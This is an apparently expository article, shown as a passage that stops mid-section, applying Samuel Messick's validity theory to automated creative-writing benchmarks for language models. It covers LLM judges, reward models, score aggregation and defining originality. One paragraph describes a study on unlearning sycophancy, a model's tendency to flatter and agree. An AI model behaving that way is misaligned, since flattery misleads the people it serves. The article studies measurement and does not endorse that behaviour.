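# Validating automated benchmarks of creative writing with Messick's theory of validity

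## What Messick meant by validity, and how a creative-writing benchmark produces a score

In an automated benchmark of creative writing, language models write stories, poems or ideas in response to fixed prompts, and a machine scores the texts. Developers use the scores to rank models, choose one for a product, and decide whether a new training method has worked. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports such conclusions. Psychologists and educational testers developed the concept over a century of work on tests for people. The most influential modern account comes from Samuel Messick (1931–1998), a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, a large US testing organization. Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the decisions they base on it, so nobody can call a test valid until someone has stated what its scores mean and what they are for.

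Arena (2026) is a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On November 22, 2026, its creative-writing leaderboard had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 1,525 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in second with 1,521. The median task cost 24 cents on the Claude model and 3 cents on the Gemini model, so a company building a story-writing app would pay eight times as much for four more points. If the points follow the Elo scale used in chess, a four-point lead means winning about 50.6% of direct comparisons. Before paying more, the company would want to know whether the gap reflects a difference in creative writing, and whether a difference of that size would matter to its users.

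An automated benchmark replaces the voters with a program, which adds another thing to justify. Novelcrafter, a company that sells writing software, runs NC-Bench, which includes a set of tests for bad writing habits. One test, *Subordinate conjunction sentence starts*, covers only sentences that open with words such as "although" or "because". Google's small Gemma 3 4B scored 42.9% on it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.7%. Arena's voters placed Claude Opus 4.6, at its high setting, 7th of 425 models and Gemma 3 4B 282nd. Both results may be accurate. The score for sentence openings misleads only when someone reads it as a ranking of how well models write.

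### Three kinds of validity become one

In the early twentieth century, most testers treated validity as the correlation between test scores and a trusted outside measure of the same attribute, called the criterion. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (Shaw and Crisp, 2011) quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that a test is "valid for anything with which it correlates".

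The weak point of criterion validity is that the criterion also has to be validated. This is a serious problem for creative writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that judge stories, used upvotes on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts to indicate which of two stories people prefer. The paper concedes that upvotes are an imperfect proxy for creative quality and may reflect the community's norms. A program that predicts upvotes well has good criterion validity for upvotes, but no correlation with upvotes can show whether upvotes track creativity.

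Content validity rests on experts' judgments of whether the tasks cover the subject. Shaw and Crisp note that these judgments tend to be subjective, that the experts sometimes have a stake in the test, and that the process doesn't involve the scores. A panel of novelists might approve forty prompts as a fair sample of short fiction, but their approval wouldn't show whether the program that rates the stories can distinguish good ones from bad ones.

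Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed construct validity in 1955 for attributes of which no existing measure is definitive. A construct is an attribute assumed to underlie test performance, such as anxiety or, in a benchmark, skill at writing original short fiction. Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating the interpretation of a test like a scientific theory. The tester writes down how the construct should relate to other things, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, then derives predictions about the scores and checks them. If a benchmark reflects skill at original fiction, published writers should outscore beginners, and adding two hundred words of padding to a story should not raise its score.

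Practitioners came to treat criterion, content and construct validity as separate ways to validate a test, and used whichever suited the one at hand. The psychologist Robert Guion mocked this in 1980 as "three different roads to psychometric salvation". Others had already begun to unify the three. Jane Loevinger argued in 1957 that construct validity contained the other two, and Cronbach in 1971 moved attention from the test to the inferences people draw from it. Messick completed the unification. In Messick's scheme, experts' approval of the prompts and a correlation with upvotes are both useful evidence about what a score means, but neither is enough alone.

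AI researchers have adopted Messick's theory, along with much of the old practice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on language-model benchmarks, presents content, convergent, discriminant and criterion validity as features of one overarching concept. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applied Messick's theory to the metrics that score machine-written text. Validation in actual studies is less thorough. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed papers in which social scientists use language models to measure things, and found that they relied mostly on convergent evidence, meaning agreement with another measure of the same construct. For eight measurement tasks in six papers, the researchers reported no validation.

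### The definition

In *Validity*, a chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, Messick (1989) defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of the degree to which evidence and theory together support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take based on them. Because validity is a judgment, no single coefficient can represent it. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, called it "a matter of degree, not all or none". Scores can therefore support a claim weakly, and new findings can strengthen or undermine the case for it.

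*Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the 1995 article that sums up Messick's theory, explains why validity does not belong to the test itself. A score depends on the tasks, the respondents, and the setting, so the same tasks may yield scores with a different meaning when the respondents or the setting change. The interpretation of the score therefore needs support, as does any action the interpretation implies.

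*StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for stories, checked an automatic method for rating stories against pairs in which the preferred story was already known. When language models had written both stories, the method picked the right one 94% of the time. When a person had written one of the two, it was right 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. These results make a fair case for using the method to compare one model's stories with another's, but almost no case for using it to claim that models now write better than people, even though the method, the scale and the program are the same. *StoryAlign* used the method only for the comparison that its evidence supported, between machine-written stories that various reward models had each chosen from 16 candidates.

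That last experiment also shows that a score can describe either a set of texts or the model that wrote them. Messick (1994), in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, observed that assessors sometimes care about a performance in its own right but more often use it to infer knowledge or skill. Picking the best of 16 stories requires judging only those 16 texts. A leaderboard position implies that the model will write this well for untried prompts too, which needs much more evidence.

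Messick's theory applies to machine-written stories without being extended. He used "score" for any summary of consistent performance, and he explicitly included scores that refer to objects, giving the "quality of artistic products" as one example.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick named two main threats to validity and thought both present in every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation means that an assessment is too narrow to cover something important. A benchmark that asks only for stories under 300 words doesn't test the ability to sustain a plot. The scoring can also be too narrow. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of models that criticize each other's drafts, used a language model to rate science-fiction stories on five aspects: the use of scientific concepts, speculative logic, character depth, world-building, and ethical and philosophical themes. None of these covers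 good jokes or well-turned sentences, so a two-page comic story with a brilliant last line would score badly on character depth and world-building and gain nothing for the line. These omissions are underrepresentation if the scores are used to support a claim about creativity in general, but harmless if the claim is only about the five listed aspects.

Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the construct reliably affects the scores. Because the effect is reliable, averaging repeated ratings does not remove it. *LLM Review* had its judge rate each story three times and averaged the results, which reduces chance variation. But a judge that rewards length will do so in all three ratings, and the average will contain the full bias. Fein and colleagues found a preference for length in their Reddit data, where the preferred story was the longer one in 65.25% of pairs. They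 removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model they trained without this step strongly favored the longer story in most cases.

Irrelevant variance can push scores down or up. Messick called it construct-irrelevant difficulty when it lowers scores, and gave the example of a science test whose wording is so hard that poor readers fail questions they could have answered. The instructions in a creative-writing benchmark can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the first version of Lech Mazur's public story benchmark, in which every story had to include ten assigned elements, among them an object, a method, a timeframe and a motivation. The judges graded how well each element fitted into the story. An inventive model that often ignores instructions loses points on those grades, and if the scores are meant to reflect originality, that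 loss is construct-irrelevant difficulty.

Messick made an exception for tests whose only aim is to predict performance in a job. If the job demands reading as well as science, the reading requirement belongs in the test. Similarly, a publisher that sends out strict briefs (a lighthouse, a wedding, 400 words, a hopeful ending) has good reason to want the score to reflect how closely a story follows the brief. The same ten elements that contaminate the score for one use of the benchmark can therefore be relevant for another.

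Construct-irrelevant easiness gives some test-takers higher scores than they deserve. Messick's example is a sight-reading exam in which the examiner unknowingly chooses a piece that some of the players have already practiced. The same problem can arise in story writing when a benchmark uses a popular prompt whose best answers were in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce someone else's idea and receive points for originality.

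The judge can create easiness too. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings by people and by a language model on 11 dimensions of creativity, for stories by human authors and stories by language models. The human raters found the two sets largely indistinguishable, with significant differences on only two dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, both in favor of the machine-written stories. The language model rated the machine-written stories far more favorably across the board. On several dimensions, including originality, it gave every one of those stories a perfect score. The disagreement alone doesn't show who is right, since the human raters may have missed something. Either way, if every model gets full marks for originality, the judge's originality scores cannot rank the models.

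Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue" and illustrated it with mathematics. Skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power" as American teachers defined the term. Fluent prose raises the same difficulty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists superficial fluency and verbosity as typical sources of irrelevant variance. That seems right for a score of originality, but a score of literary skill is partly meant to measure fluency. The designer therefore has to define the construct before looking for irrelevant variance.

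### Six aspects of one validity

Messick treated validity as a unified concept, but divided the evidence for it into six aspects so that the concept would not be vague. The aspects work as a checklist, and a designer who leaves one out must explain why the omission does no harm.

| Aspect | What it covers | Question for a creative-writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevance, representativeness and technical quality of the tasks | Do the prompts cover the kinds of writing in the claim, in sensible proportions? |
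| Substantive | A theory of how respondents produce their answers, with evidence that they really work that way | Do the models compose these stories or reproduce ones from their training data? |
| Structural | Fit between the scoring rule and the make-up of the construct | Should polished prose make up for a stale idea? |
| Generalizability | Whether the meaning of the score holds across tasks, settings, groups, occasions and raters | Would the ranking survive new prompts, fresh stories and a different judge? |
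| External | Expected high and low relations with other measures | Do scores agree with readers' ratings of originality, and differ from measures of length or grammar? |
| Consequential | Value implications of the score, and actual and potential effects of using it | What do developers do because of the score, and does any harm trace back to a flaw in it? |

Versions of this list circulate in computer science, sometimes with a piece missing. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) restates the substantive aspect as the question of whether the construct has a sound theoretical foundation. Messick also wanted testers to show that respondents engage the processes the theory describes, and he suggested think-aloud protocols, eye movements and response times as ways to find out. A language model has no eye movements to track, but evidence about process still matters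 because a story that a model invented and one that it copied from an obscure magazine can look equally original. The closest equivalent is a search of the training data for near-copies, where the developer allows it.

The same book narrows the external aspect to whether the score predicts outside criteria. This leaves out discriminant evidence, which shows that a score differs from measures of other constructs. The omission is serious for creative writing, because a scorer that only measured length might still agree with readers more often than not, and only comparing its scores with length would reveal this.

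*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) objects that once validity includes background assumptions, related evidence and ethical consequences, as it does for Messick, it becomes hard to say where anybody has established it. A more serious problem, the paper argues, is that his account gives little help in theorizing the construct, which is the help that abstract constructs such as reasoning or morality need most. This second objection is a strong one for creativity, because a designer could fill in all six rows of the table and still not know what originality is. Messick does require a theory of the domain and makes the choice of tasks and scoring rules depend on it, but that theory has to come from people who study writing and creativity. The first objection seems weaker, because a designer who names one interpretation and one use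 needs less evidence.

### Evidence and consequences, interpretation and use

Messick also arranged validity in a two-by-two table. The rows are the grounds for justifying a test (evidence and consequences), and the columns are what people do with a score (interpret it and use it).

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility for the purpose |
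| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus value implications | Construct validity, relevance, utility and value implications, plus social consequences |

A recent paper can illustrate the cells. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that reduces sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree. To test whether this improved creativity, the researchers had the original and altered models write stories from LitBench prompts, and a reward model picked a winner from each pair. They also ran EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a public benchmark, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge.

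The evidence for interpreting the score starts with the reward model's instructions, which describe its task as predicting the preferences people express through Reddit's voting system. A higher win rate is therefore evidence that Reddit users would probably upvote the stories. Interpreting it as a measure of "creativity", the word used in the title, requires a further argument connecting upvotes with creativity. To justify using the score, a developer deciding whether to adopt the method would also need evidence that Reddit users' taste is relevant to its own customers and that the benchmark is informative enough to be worth the cost of running it.

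The label "creativity" has value implications because it is a term of praise, unlike "predicted upvotes". Messick named creativity among the constructs whose value implications are arguable and may go beyond what the measure can support. If many developers tuned their models on such win rates, the social consequences might include a drift of machine fiction toward the twist endings and punchlines that do well on one forum.

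Messick put construct validity in all four cells to stress that they are parts of one thing. The abstract of *Validity* (Messick, 1987), an earlier book-length report, calls them facets rather than types. Readers have often treated them as separate types anyway. Shepard (2016), an education researcher sympathetic to Messick's broad view, called the table a mistake because it led readers to separate things that belong together. Messick had partly conceded the point by admitting that the distinctions might seem fuzzy, since interpreting a score is already a way of using it. The table is more useful for raising questions than for sorting evidence into categories.

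The bottom row gave rise to the phrase "consequential validity", which Messick rejected. Messick argued that the effects of using a score both grow out of its meaning and add to it, so they cannot form a separate type of validity. Whether a bad effect makes a use invalid depends on where the effect comes from. If a magazine stops buying very short stories from people because a sound benchmark has established that a model writes them well, that raises a hard policy question but does not count against the benchmark's validity. But if a developer scraps a model with a terse style because the judge rewards length, the harm comes from irrelevant variance and does count against the validity of the score.

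The phrase caught on anyway. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), for example, treats content validity and consequential validity as two types of validity that are particularly relevant to governing AI. Measurement theorists still disagree about whether consequences are part of validity.

### "Authentic" and "direct" as promises

A benchmark that has models write stories looks more trustworthy than a multiple-choice quiz about stories. American school reformers made a similar argument in the 1990s when they pressed for performance assessments, in which students produce open-ended work for others to judge. They recommended these assessments as authentic, meaning that the tasks resemble what people do outside the test, and direct, meaning that assessors observe the performance itself without an artificial answer format.

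Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, read "authentic" and "direct" as promissory claims about validity. Authenticity is supposed to offset construct underrepresentation, since a realistic task should leave out little that matters. Directness is supposed to offset irrelevant variance, since an open response has no answer format to interfere. Designers have to find out whether these claims hold for their assessment. Messick (1996), in *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, similarly advised language testers to examine authenticity and directness before trying to prove a test valid by its good influence on teaching.

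Story benchmarks are only partly authentic tests of writing. Writers choose their subjects, set drafts aside, revise and listen to editors, whereas a typical benchmark uses a single draft written to a stranger's prompt. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of how models judge predictable writing, stories were limited to 220 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or a paragraph or two.

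The claim to directness is weaker. The story is a direct sample of the model's writing, but the number on the leaderboard is not, because it depends on how an automated scorer judges the story. Human essay exams depend on raters in the same way, and testers worry about raters for the same reason.

### From prompt to ranking

A creative-writing benchmark has five parts: prompts, generated texts, a scorer, a rule for aggregating scores and a ranking. The example benchmark, invented here to illustrate the arithmetic, has 40 prompts, each asking for a complete story of at most 300 words. Eight models each write three stories per prompt, which makes 120 stories per model and 960 in all. A language model gives every story two ratings from 1 to 10, one for originality and one for craft.

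**Prompts** limit what a benchmark can sample. LitBench draws its prompts from Reddit. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* used ten prompts for flash fiction, including one about the last phone call ever made.

**Generated texts.** A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt yields a new story every time. A careful designer therefore collects several stories per prompt. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* collected 20 per prompt from each model and fixed the temperature and top-p, two settings that control how random the word choices are. Other settings could produce different stories and scores, so a benchmark score strictly describes a model at particular settings.

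**The scorer.** Anything that turns a text into a number can fill this role, and three kinds are in common use.

- A formula applies a fixed rule to the words. BLEU and ROUGE count overlaps with a reference text, semantic distance measures how far apart words or texts lie in a numerical representation of meaning, and NC-Bench's test of sentence openings is a simpler case.
- A reward model is a model that developers have trained on human preferences to score texts, often so that they can use the scores to train other models.
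- An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model with a prompt that tells it to rate texts or to choose between them.

Formulas take little compute and give the same answer every time. Measuring overlap with a reference text makes sense in translation, where good translations of a sentence resemble each other. But two excellent stories from the same prompt may not share a single phrase, and Fein and colleagues consider such metrics poorly suited to open-ended writing.

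A reward model learns from pairs. In the Bradley–Terry version, which Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, the model gives each story a score *r*, and the difference between two scores stands for the probability that people prefer story A to story B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. The loss is 0.31 if the winner led by a point and 1.31 if it trailed by a point, so training penalizes confident errors most. On 2,480 pairs that Fein and colleagues held out for testing, the best reward models matched the upvotes 78% of the time. The best LLM judge they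 tried without such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, matched them 73% of the time.

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, so the prompt's wording is part of the measuring instrument. *LLM Review* asked GPT-4o to rate each aspect from 0 to 5, where 0 meant poor quality and possible plagiarism, and 5 meant good quality and high creativity. This scale combines originality and quality, so a very original but clumsy story has no obvious place on it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* used a prompt that showed two stories and stopped just before naming the more creative one, and the researchers recorded the probabilities each judge assigned to the possible continuations. They first checked that each judge could do the task, because a model that cannot judge still produces probabilities. In a pilot, the check worked when the prompt asked which response was "better" and failed when it asked which was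 "more creative", so the researchers used "better" in the check and reported the change. If a leaderboard made the same change without reporting it and kept "creativity" in its title, few readers would know that its judge had been asked which response was better.

**Aggregation.** The example benchmark averages the two ratings of each story, then averages the results over a model's 120 stories. Suppose Model A ends with 7.4 and Model B with 7.1. Averaging the two ratings assumes that strength in one quality of creative writing can make up for weakness in the other. A story rated 9 for originality and 5 for craft gets 7, as does a story rated 5 and 9 or one rated 7 for both. If good fiction needs both qualities at once, taking the lower rating would fit better, and the three stories would get 5, 5 and 7. Messick raised the same issue about a mathematics placement test that used a total score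 across skills, and asked whether minimum requirements for each skill might place students better.

Designers can also aggregate comparisons. Suppose the judge reads A's and B's stories in 120 matched pairs and picks A's 66 times. A's win rate is 55%, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a rating lead of 0.20 over B. When there are many models, a program finds the ratings that best fit all the comparisons.

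**The ranking.** Sorting the models by score discards the distances between them, so a lead of 0.3 and a lead of 3 both appear as one place. Mazur's benchmark later changed from grades on a 0–10 scale to pairwise comparisons. Epoch AI explains that the new ratings center on zero for the current pool of models, and that the program re-estimates them as models enter or leave the pool. A model's rating can therefore fall when strong models are added, even though its stories haven't changed. For that reason Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the results and kept the last set of 0–10 grades, from August 2025.

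## Stating what the score means and what it is for

In the worked example, Model A scored 7.4 and Model B scored 7.1. Before publishing those scores, the designer should write an interpretation and use statement, which explains what a 7.4 means and how people should use it. A first attempt might be "The score measures a model's creativity. People should use it to choose a model." This doesn't specify what kind of writing the designer means, whose opinion of the writing counts, or which choices the score is good enough to inform.

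From here on, the example benchmark is larger. It keeps the 40 prompts but now has 20 models, which makes 2,400 stories, and two LLM judges from different developers. Each judge rates every story for originality and for craft, which makes 9,600 ratings. The designer intends the scores for two uses. One is a public ranking for people who want a model to write very short fiction. The other is a training reward, where a developer scores a model's stories during training and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well.

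### Four steps from a story to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned the broad theory of validity into a procedure, which *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) sets out at length. The tester first writes down the chain of inferences that leads from a performance to a decision, then checks whether each inference holds. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to the method for medical educators, advises collecting evidence for every inference and concentrating on the most questionable assumptions. The chain for the public ranking has four inferences.

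| Step | What the designer assumes | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from text to rating | The ratings reflect the story's originality and craft | The judges favor longer stories |
| Generalization: from ratings to expected score | The average over these 120 stories is close to what the model would get over all prompts of this kind, all the stories it might write and all suitable judges | With 40 new prompts, Models A and B swap places |
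| Extrapolation: from expected score to construct | A model with a high expected score is good at writing original short fiction outside the benchmark | The model handles a tidy prompt well and a user's half-formed idea badly |
| Decision: from construct to action | People who choose by rank get better stories | The top six models are so close that price should decide |

A benchmark can satisfy one step and fail another. A judge that consistently favors long stories will produce a very stable ranking, which satisfies the second step but not the first. Human raters can also favor length. Lane's *Validity Evidence for Assessments* describes a study of state exams in Kansas in which longer answers got higher marks in every grade of the reading exam, although the scoring guide did not mention length. The researchers suspected that the raters, who were teachers, were used to rewarding effort.

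The list of assumptions also depends on the decision. Lane's example is an exam that students must pass to graduate from high school. One proposition that needs support is that their schools taught the material. It needs support because the state will withhold diplomas based on the scores, not because of anything in the exam questions. Similarly, the training reward depends on the assumption that the ratings stay accurate for the new kinds of story that training will produce, while the ranking doesn't depend on it.

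Shepard thinks Kane's approach answers the complaint that Messick's concept of validity is too broad to be practical, because the approach shows which claims to investigate first. Messick also found it helpful, but warned that the argument may be incomplete. Kane's own example, from 1992, was the mathematics placement test with the total score, and none of the seven assumptions Kane listed for it covered adding skills together. The example benchmark averages originality and craft, so its designer should state in the first step, where a critic can see it, that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

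### Judging the story or judging the model

Which of the four steps need evidence depends on whether the story is itself the target of the assessment or, in Messick's word, a "vehicle" for inferring skill. An editor who uses the two LLM judges to pick the best of twelve machine-written stories needs evidence for only the first and last steps. In the public ranking, each story is a vehicle, so all four steps need evidence.

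Skipping the middle steps matters because the editor relies on ratings of single stories. Suppose chance moves each story's overall rating up or down by about a point (a standard deviation of 1). Averaged over a model's 120 stories, that noise falls to 1/√120, or about 0.09 points. But if the editor compares two stories whose true merit differs by half a point, the worse one will get the higher rating about 36% of the time. A benchmark can therefore rank models well even if its judge is too erratic to choose between two stories. Conversely, even excellent ratings of single stories provide little evidence about a model that has written only three.

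The training reward falls between these cases. It scores single stories, but the developer uses it to improve the model that writes them. Random error matters less than it does for the editor because training averages over many stories, but any consistent bias in the judge affects all of them.

The choice also determines how much a story's origin matters. If a model copied its story from an obscure magazine, the editor still has a good story, though publishing it may infringe copyright. But the copy is useless for the ranking because it isn't evidence of the model's skill.

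Researchers disagree about whether good work is enough to call its producer creative. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) reports a working rule from computational creativity that an AI system can count as creative if people would call its outputs creative had a person made them. *Creativity in AI* (2024), a survey, cites a counterexample from the philosopher Berys Gaut. Movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds that are valuable and sometimes original, yet hardly anyone would call the movements creative. If Gaut is right, 2,400 excellent stories would not settle whether any of the 20 models was creative. The designer can avoid this dispute by claiming only that a model is skilled at writing original stories.

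### Starting from a task or from a construct

Messick also distinguished task-driven from construct-driven assessment. A task-driven design starts with something people want done. A company that sells a bedtime-story app, for example, might collect a few hundred real requests and score models' stories by how much parents like them. The company would need evidence that the requests are typical and that its scores match parents' judgments. It wouldn't need a theory of creativity, but its scores wouldn't show which model writes the best flash fiction for adults.

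A construct-driven design begins with the skill to be measured. The designer asks what kinds of writing would reveal it, chooses prompts that call for that writing, and derives the rating scales from the definition of the skill. This design allows a claim that extends beyond the particular prompts. To support that claim, the designer must define the skill, argue that the prompts cover it, and provide evidence that performance on different prompts reflects one skill.

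Performance on one task often doesn't carry over to another. *Validity Considerations in Complex Task Design* (Tannenbaum and Katz, 2021) describes assessment centers, where employers put job candidates through several exercises to measure the same few qualities. Differences between the exercises tend to explain more of the variation in performance than the qualities do. If the same is true of story prompts, a model's rating on prompts about phone calls may reveal little about how well it would write about a funeral, and a score for "skill at short fiction" would be an average of unrelated abilities.

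The worst approach is to gather prompts from whatever collection is at hand and then name the benchmark after a psychological construct. The claim is then as broad as in a construct-driven design, but nobody has collected the evidence to support it. The example benchmark is presented as a measure of a skill, so its designer has to define that skill.

### Defining the construct

Most definitions of creativity have two criteria, usually novelty and usefulness (Simonton, 2012, *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*). Others add a third. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, for example, requires ideas to be novel, valuable and surprising.

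Both halves of the standard definition are hard to apply to fiction. Novelty depends on the body of work a story is compared with. Donald MacKinnon's encyclopedia entry *Creativity* describes a child whose ideas are new to the child but occur to practically every child. Similarly, a lighthouse keeper who turns out to be a ghost might be unique among the benchmark's 2,400 stories and still be a cliché to anyone who reads ghost stories. The designer has to choose the comparison, and published short fiction suits the claim better than the other models' output.

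Usefulness fits creative writing even less well. *Creativity Is Optimal Novelty and Maximal Positive Affect* (2021) notes that asking how a symphony is useful invites subjective answers and seems to miss the point. It considers "value" and "satisfaction" as replacements, which are easier to apply to a story but depend on the reader.

Messick had worked on this problem himself twenty-five years before the *Validity* chapter. In *The Person, the Product, and the Response*, Jackson and Messick (1964) proposed four criteria for a creative product and paired each with a standard for judging it and the response it evokes in a viewer or reader.

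| Criterion | Judging standard | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusualness | Norms: how rare the product is among comparable ones | Surprise |
| Appropriateness | Context: how well it fits the situation, and how well its parts fit together | Satisfaction |
| Transformation | Constraints: whether it overcomes limits that others take as given | Stimulation |
| Condensation | Summary power: how much meaning it concentrates | Savoring |

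The criteria run from simple to complex. If a prompt asks for a story about the last phone call ever made, a page of random words would be unusual, while a tearful goodbye would be appropriate. A story written as the itemized bill for the call might count as a transformation, since it does without the narrator that the prompt seems to require. If the charges meant more at each reading, the story would also have condensation, the quality that, in Jackson and Messick's words, rewards "close and repeated examination".

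**Unusualness** is the easiest of the four for a machine to score. A program can compare a story with a large collection and compute how far it lies from the rest. But random words also lie far from everything else. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026), which offers a mathematical account of creative quality, argues that surprise alone cannot separate meaningful surprise from noise. It replaces entropy, H(X), which is the unpredictability of a text X, with the mutual information between the text and the constraints on it, Y:

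I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows the constraints. Knowing them doesn't make random letters any easier to predict, so the two terms cancel and the score is zero. A strange last line that follows from everything before it scores well, because the story makes an otherwise unexpected sentence likely. The formula thus combines unusualness with appropriateness. But it would need a rich set of constraints to work. If Y were only the prompt, a model could score well by repeating the prompt word for word, since that text is improbable in general but easy to predict from the prompt.

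An automated scorer can partly measure **appropriateness**. A judge can check whether a story contains a phone call and whether that call is the last one. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) had experts assess AI-made visual designs and found that they agreed more about how well a design followed its prompt than about its visual appeal. Once a design was technically competent, rankings increasingly reflected personal taste. A scorer of fiction will probably do best at judging the outward fit between story and prompt, where people agree, and have less agreement to learn from when judging whether the parts of the story belong together.

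**Transformation** is harder because the standard way to detect it is through people's reactions. In *Transformational Power as a Possible Index of Creativity*, Feldman, Marrinan and Hartfeldt (1972) trained two judges to record their own responses to answers from 87 people who had taken the Torrance test of creative thinking. The judges looked for answers that broke the constraints of the task and made them think. They accepted 93 of the 846 answers that the test's own scoring treated as highly creative. Among the unusual questions people wrote about tin cans, the judges accepted one about why we don't build cans that self-destruct after use, but not "How much tin is in tin cans?" The six most powerful transformations did not always come from the people with the highest Torrance scores, so a test can reward unusual answers and miss this quality. The evidence is thin because there were only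 two judges, both had the same training, and nobody checked their choices against creative work outside the test.

An LLM judge will give a text a score for "makes the reader see the subject in a new way". That score is a prediction of how readers would respond, and only reports from readers can show whether it is accurate.

**Condensation** is harder to measure, because the designer would have to ask readers weeks later which stories they had gone back to. Upvotes cast after one quick reading probably contain little of this information, and a reward model trained on them can't recover what is missing.

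Readers also differ in what they respond to. *Beyond the words* (2024) studied how people judge the creativity of poems. Readers who scored high on openness, a personality trait linked to interest in art, gave particular weight to aesthetic appeal, while the usual criteria of novelty, usefulness and surprise seemed to suit less open readers better. The statement of what the score means therefore has to specify which readers it refers to. In the example benchmark, these will be adults who regularly read short fiction.

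For the example benchmark, "original" will mean unusual among published short stories and appropriate to the prompt. The claim does not include transformation or condensation. The other rating, craft, covers control of language and structure. Jackson and Messick's table has no row for craft. The closest criterion is MacKinnon's elegance, in which apparent simplicity hides great complexity.

### Relating the construct to other things

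Timo Freiesleben argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that a chain of inferences gives little help in working out what the construct is, an objection he raises against both Kane and Messick. Kane partly shared this view. He held that inferences about theoretical constructs typically rest on a nomological network, the theory of expected relations that Cronbach and Meehl described.

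Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw up the network first, then build a benchmark for each narrow task in it, combine the results into scores for broader capabilities, and check whether those scores correlate as the theory predicts. The worked example is reasoning, with a network taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. In that network, reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and it should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either a benchmark or the theory is wrong, and no general rule determines which. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still new.

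Creativity is a harder case than reasoning, because the designer has no theory of comparable standing to borrow. MacKinnon even suggested that creativity might not be a theoretical construct at all, only "a general rubric, under which fall a variety of evaluative concerns". If so, nobody can draw a network for creativity as a whole. A designer can still draw a small one for skill at original short fiction, and commit to it before seeing any scores:

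- Scores should correlate strongly with experienced readers' ratings of the same stories.
- Scores should correlate with how well the same models write longer fiction.
- The correlation with tests of mathematics and programming should be positive but clearly weaker.
- Among stories that fit within the 300-word limit, length should make almost no difference.

Freiesleben notes that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running more benchmarks on the same models is easy. The number of models is a tighter limit. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. This interval assumes the models are independent, but several versions from one developer are not. The example benchmark could distinguish a strong relation from none, but not a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

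### What to call it

A designer could publish these same scores as "creativity" or as "prompt-following fiction quality", and people would use them differently. Freiesleben observes that when people see a word such as "reasoning" applied to a model, they read it as they would for a person and infer a range of related abilities. Someone who sees a model at the top of a creativity leaderboard may well choose it to write advertising slogans or suggest research ideas, though 300-word stories are poor evidence that it can do either.

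Messick traced the values in a score to three sources: the label, the theory behind the label, and the ideology behind the theory. Calling something "creative" praises it. Under the theory that creative things are novel and useful, a story is the solution to a problem. That theory may rest on a belief that new things are better than familiar ones. Many devoted readers of detective novels would disagree. Gaut points out that people can be creative in designing instruments of torture, so the praise isn't always deserved.

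"Prompt-following fiction quality" carries values too, since it treats obedience to the prompt as a merit. Messick did not ask for labels free of values, only for ones whose values the measure can support. The duller label passes more easily, because the judges really do reward stories that fit the prompt. It is a little too narrow for the example benchmark, whose judges also rate originality, so the designer settles on "original short fiction from prompts". The full statement reads:

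> A higher score indicates greater skill at writing original, well-crafted English stories of up to 300 words from a single prompt, in one attempt, with the published settings. A story is original if adults who regularly read short fiction judge it unusual among published short stories and appropriate to the prompt. The score is for ranking models that people might use to write such stories. Using it as a training reward requires separate evidence. The score does not support comparisons with human writers, or claims about longer fiction or creativity in general.

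### Rival explanations for a high score

Messick also recommended looking at a score from several value perspectives and using each to think of other explanations for it. Someone who admires plain prose would wonder whether the judges just like ornate writing. A developer might suspect that the ranking only shows which models are newest and largest. The designer lists four rival explanations and gives each a prediction that could show whether it explains the scores.

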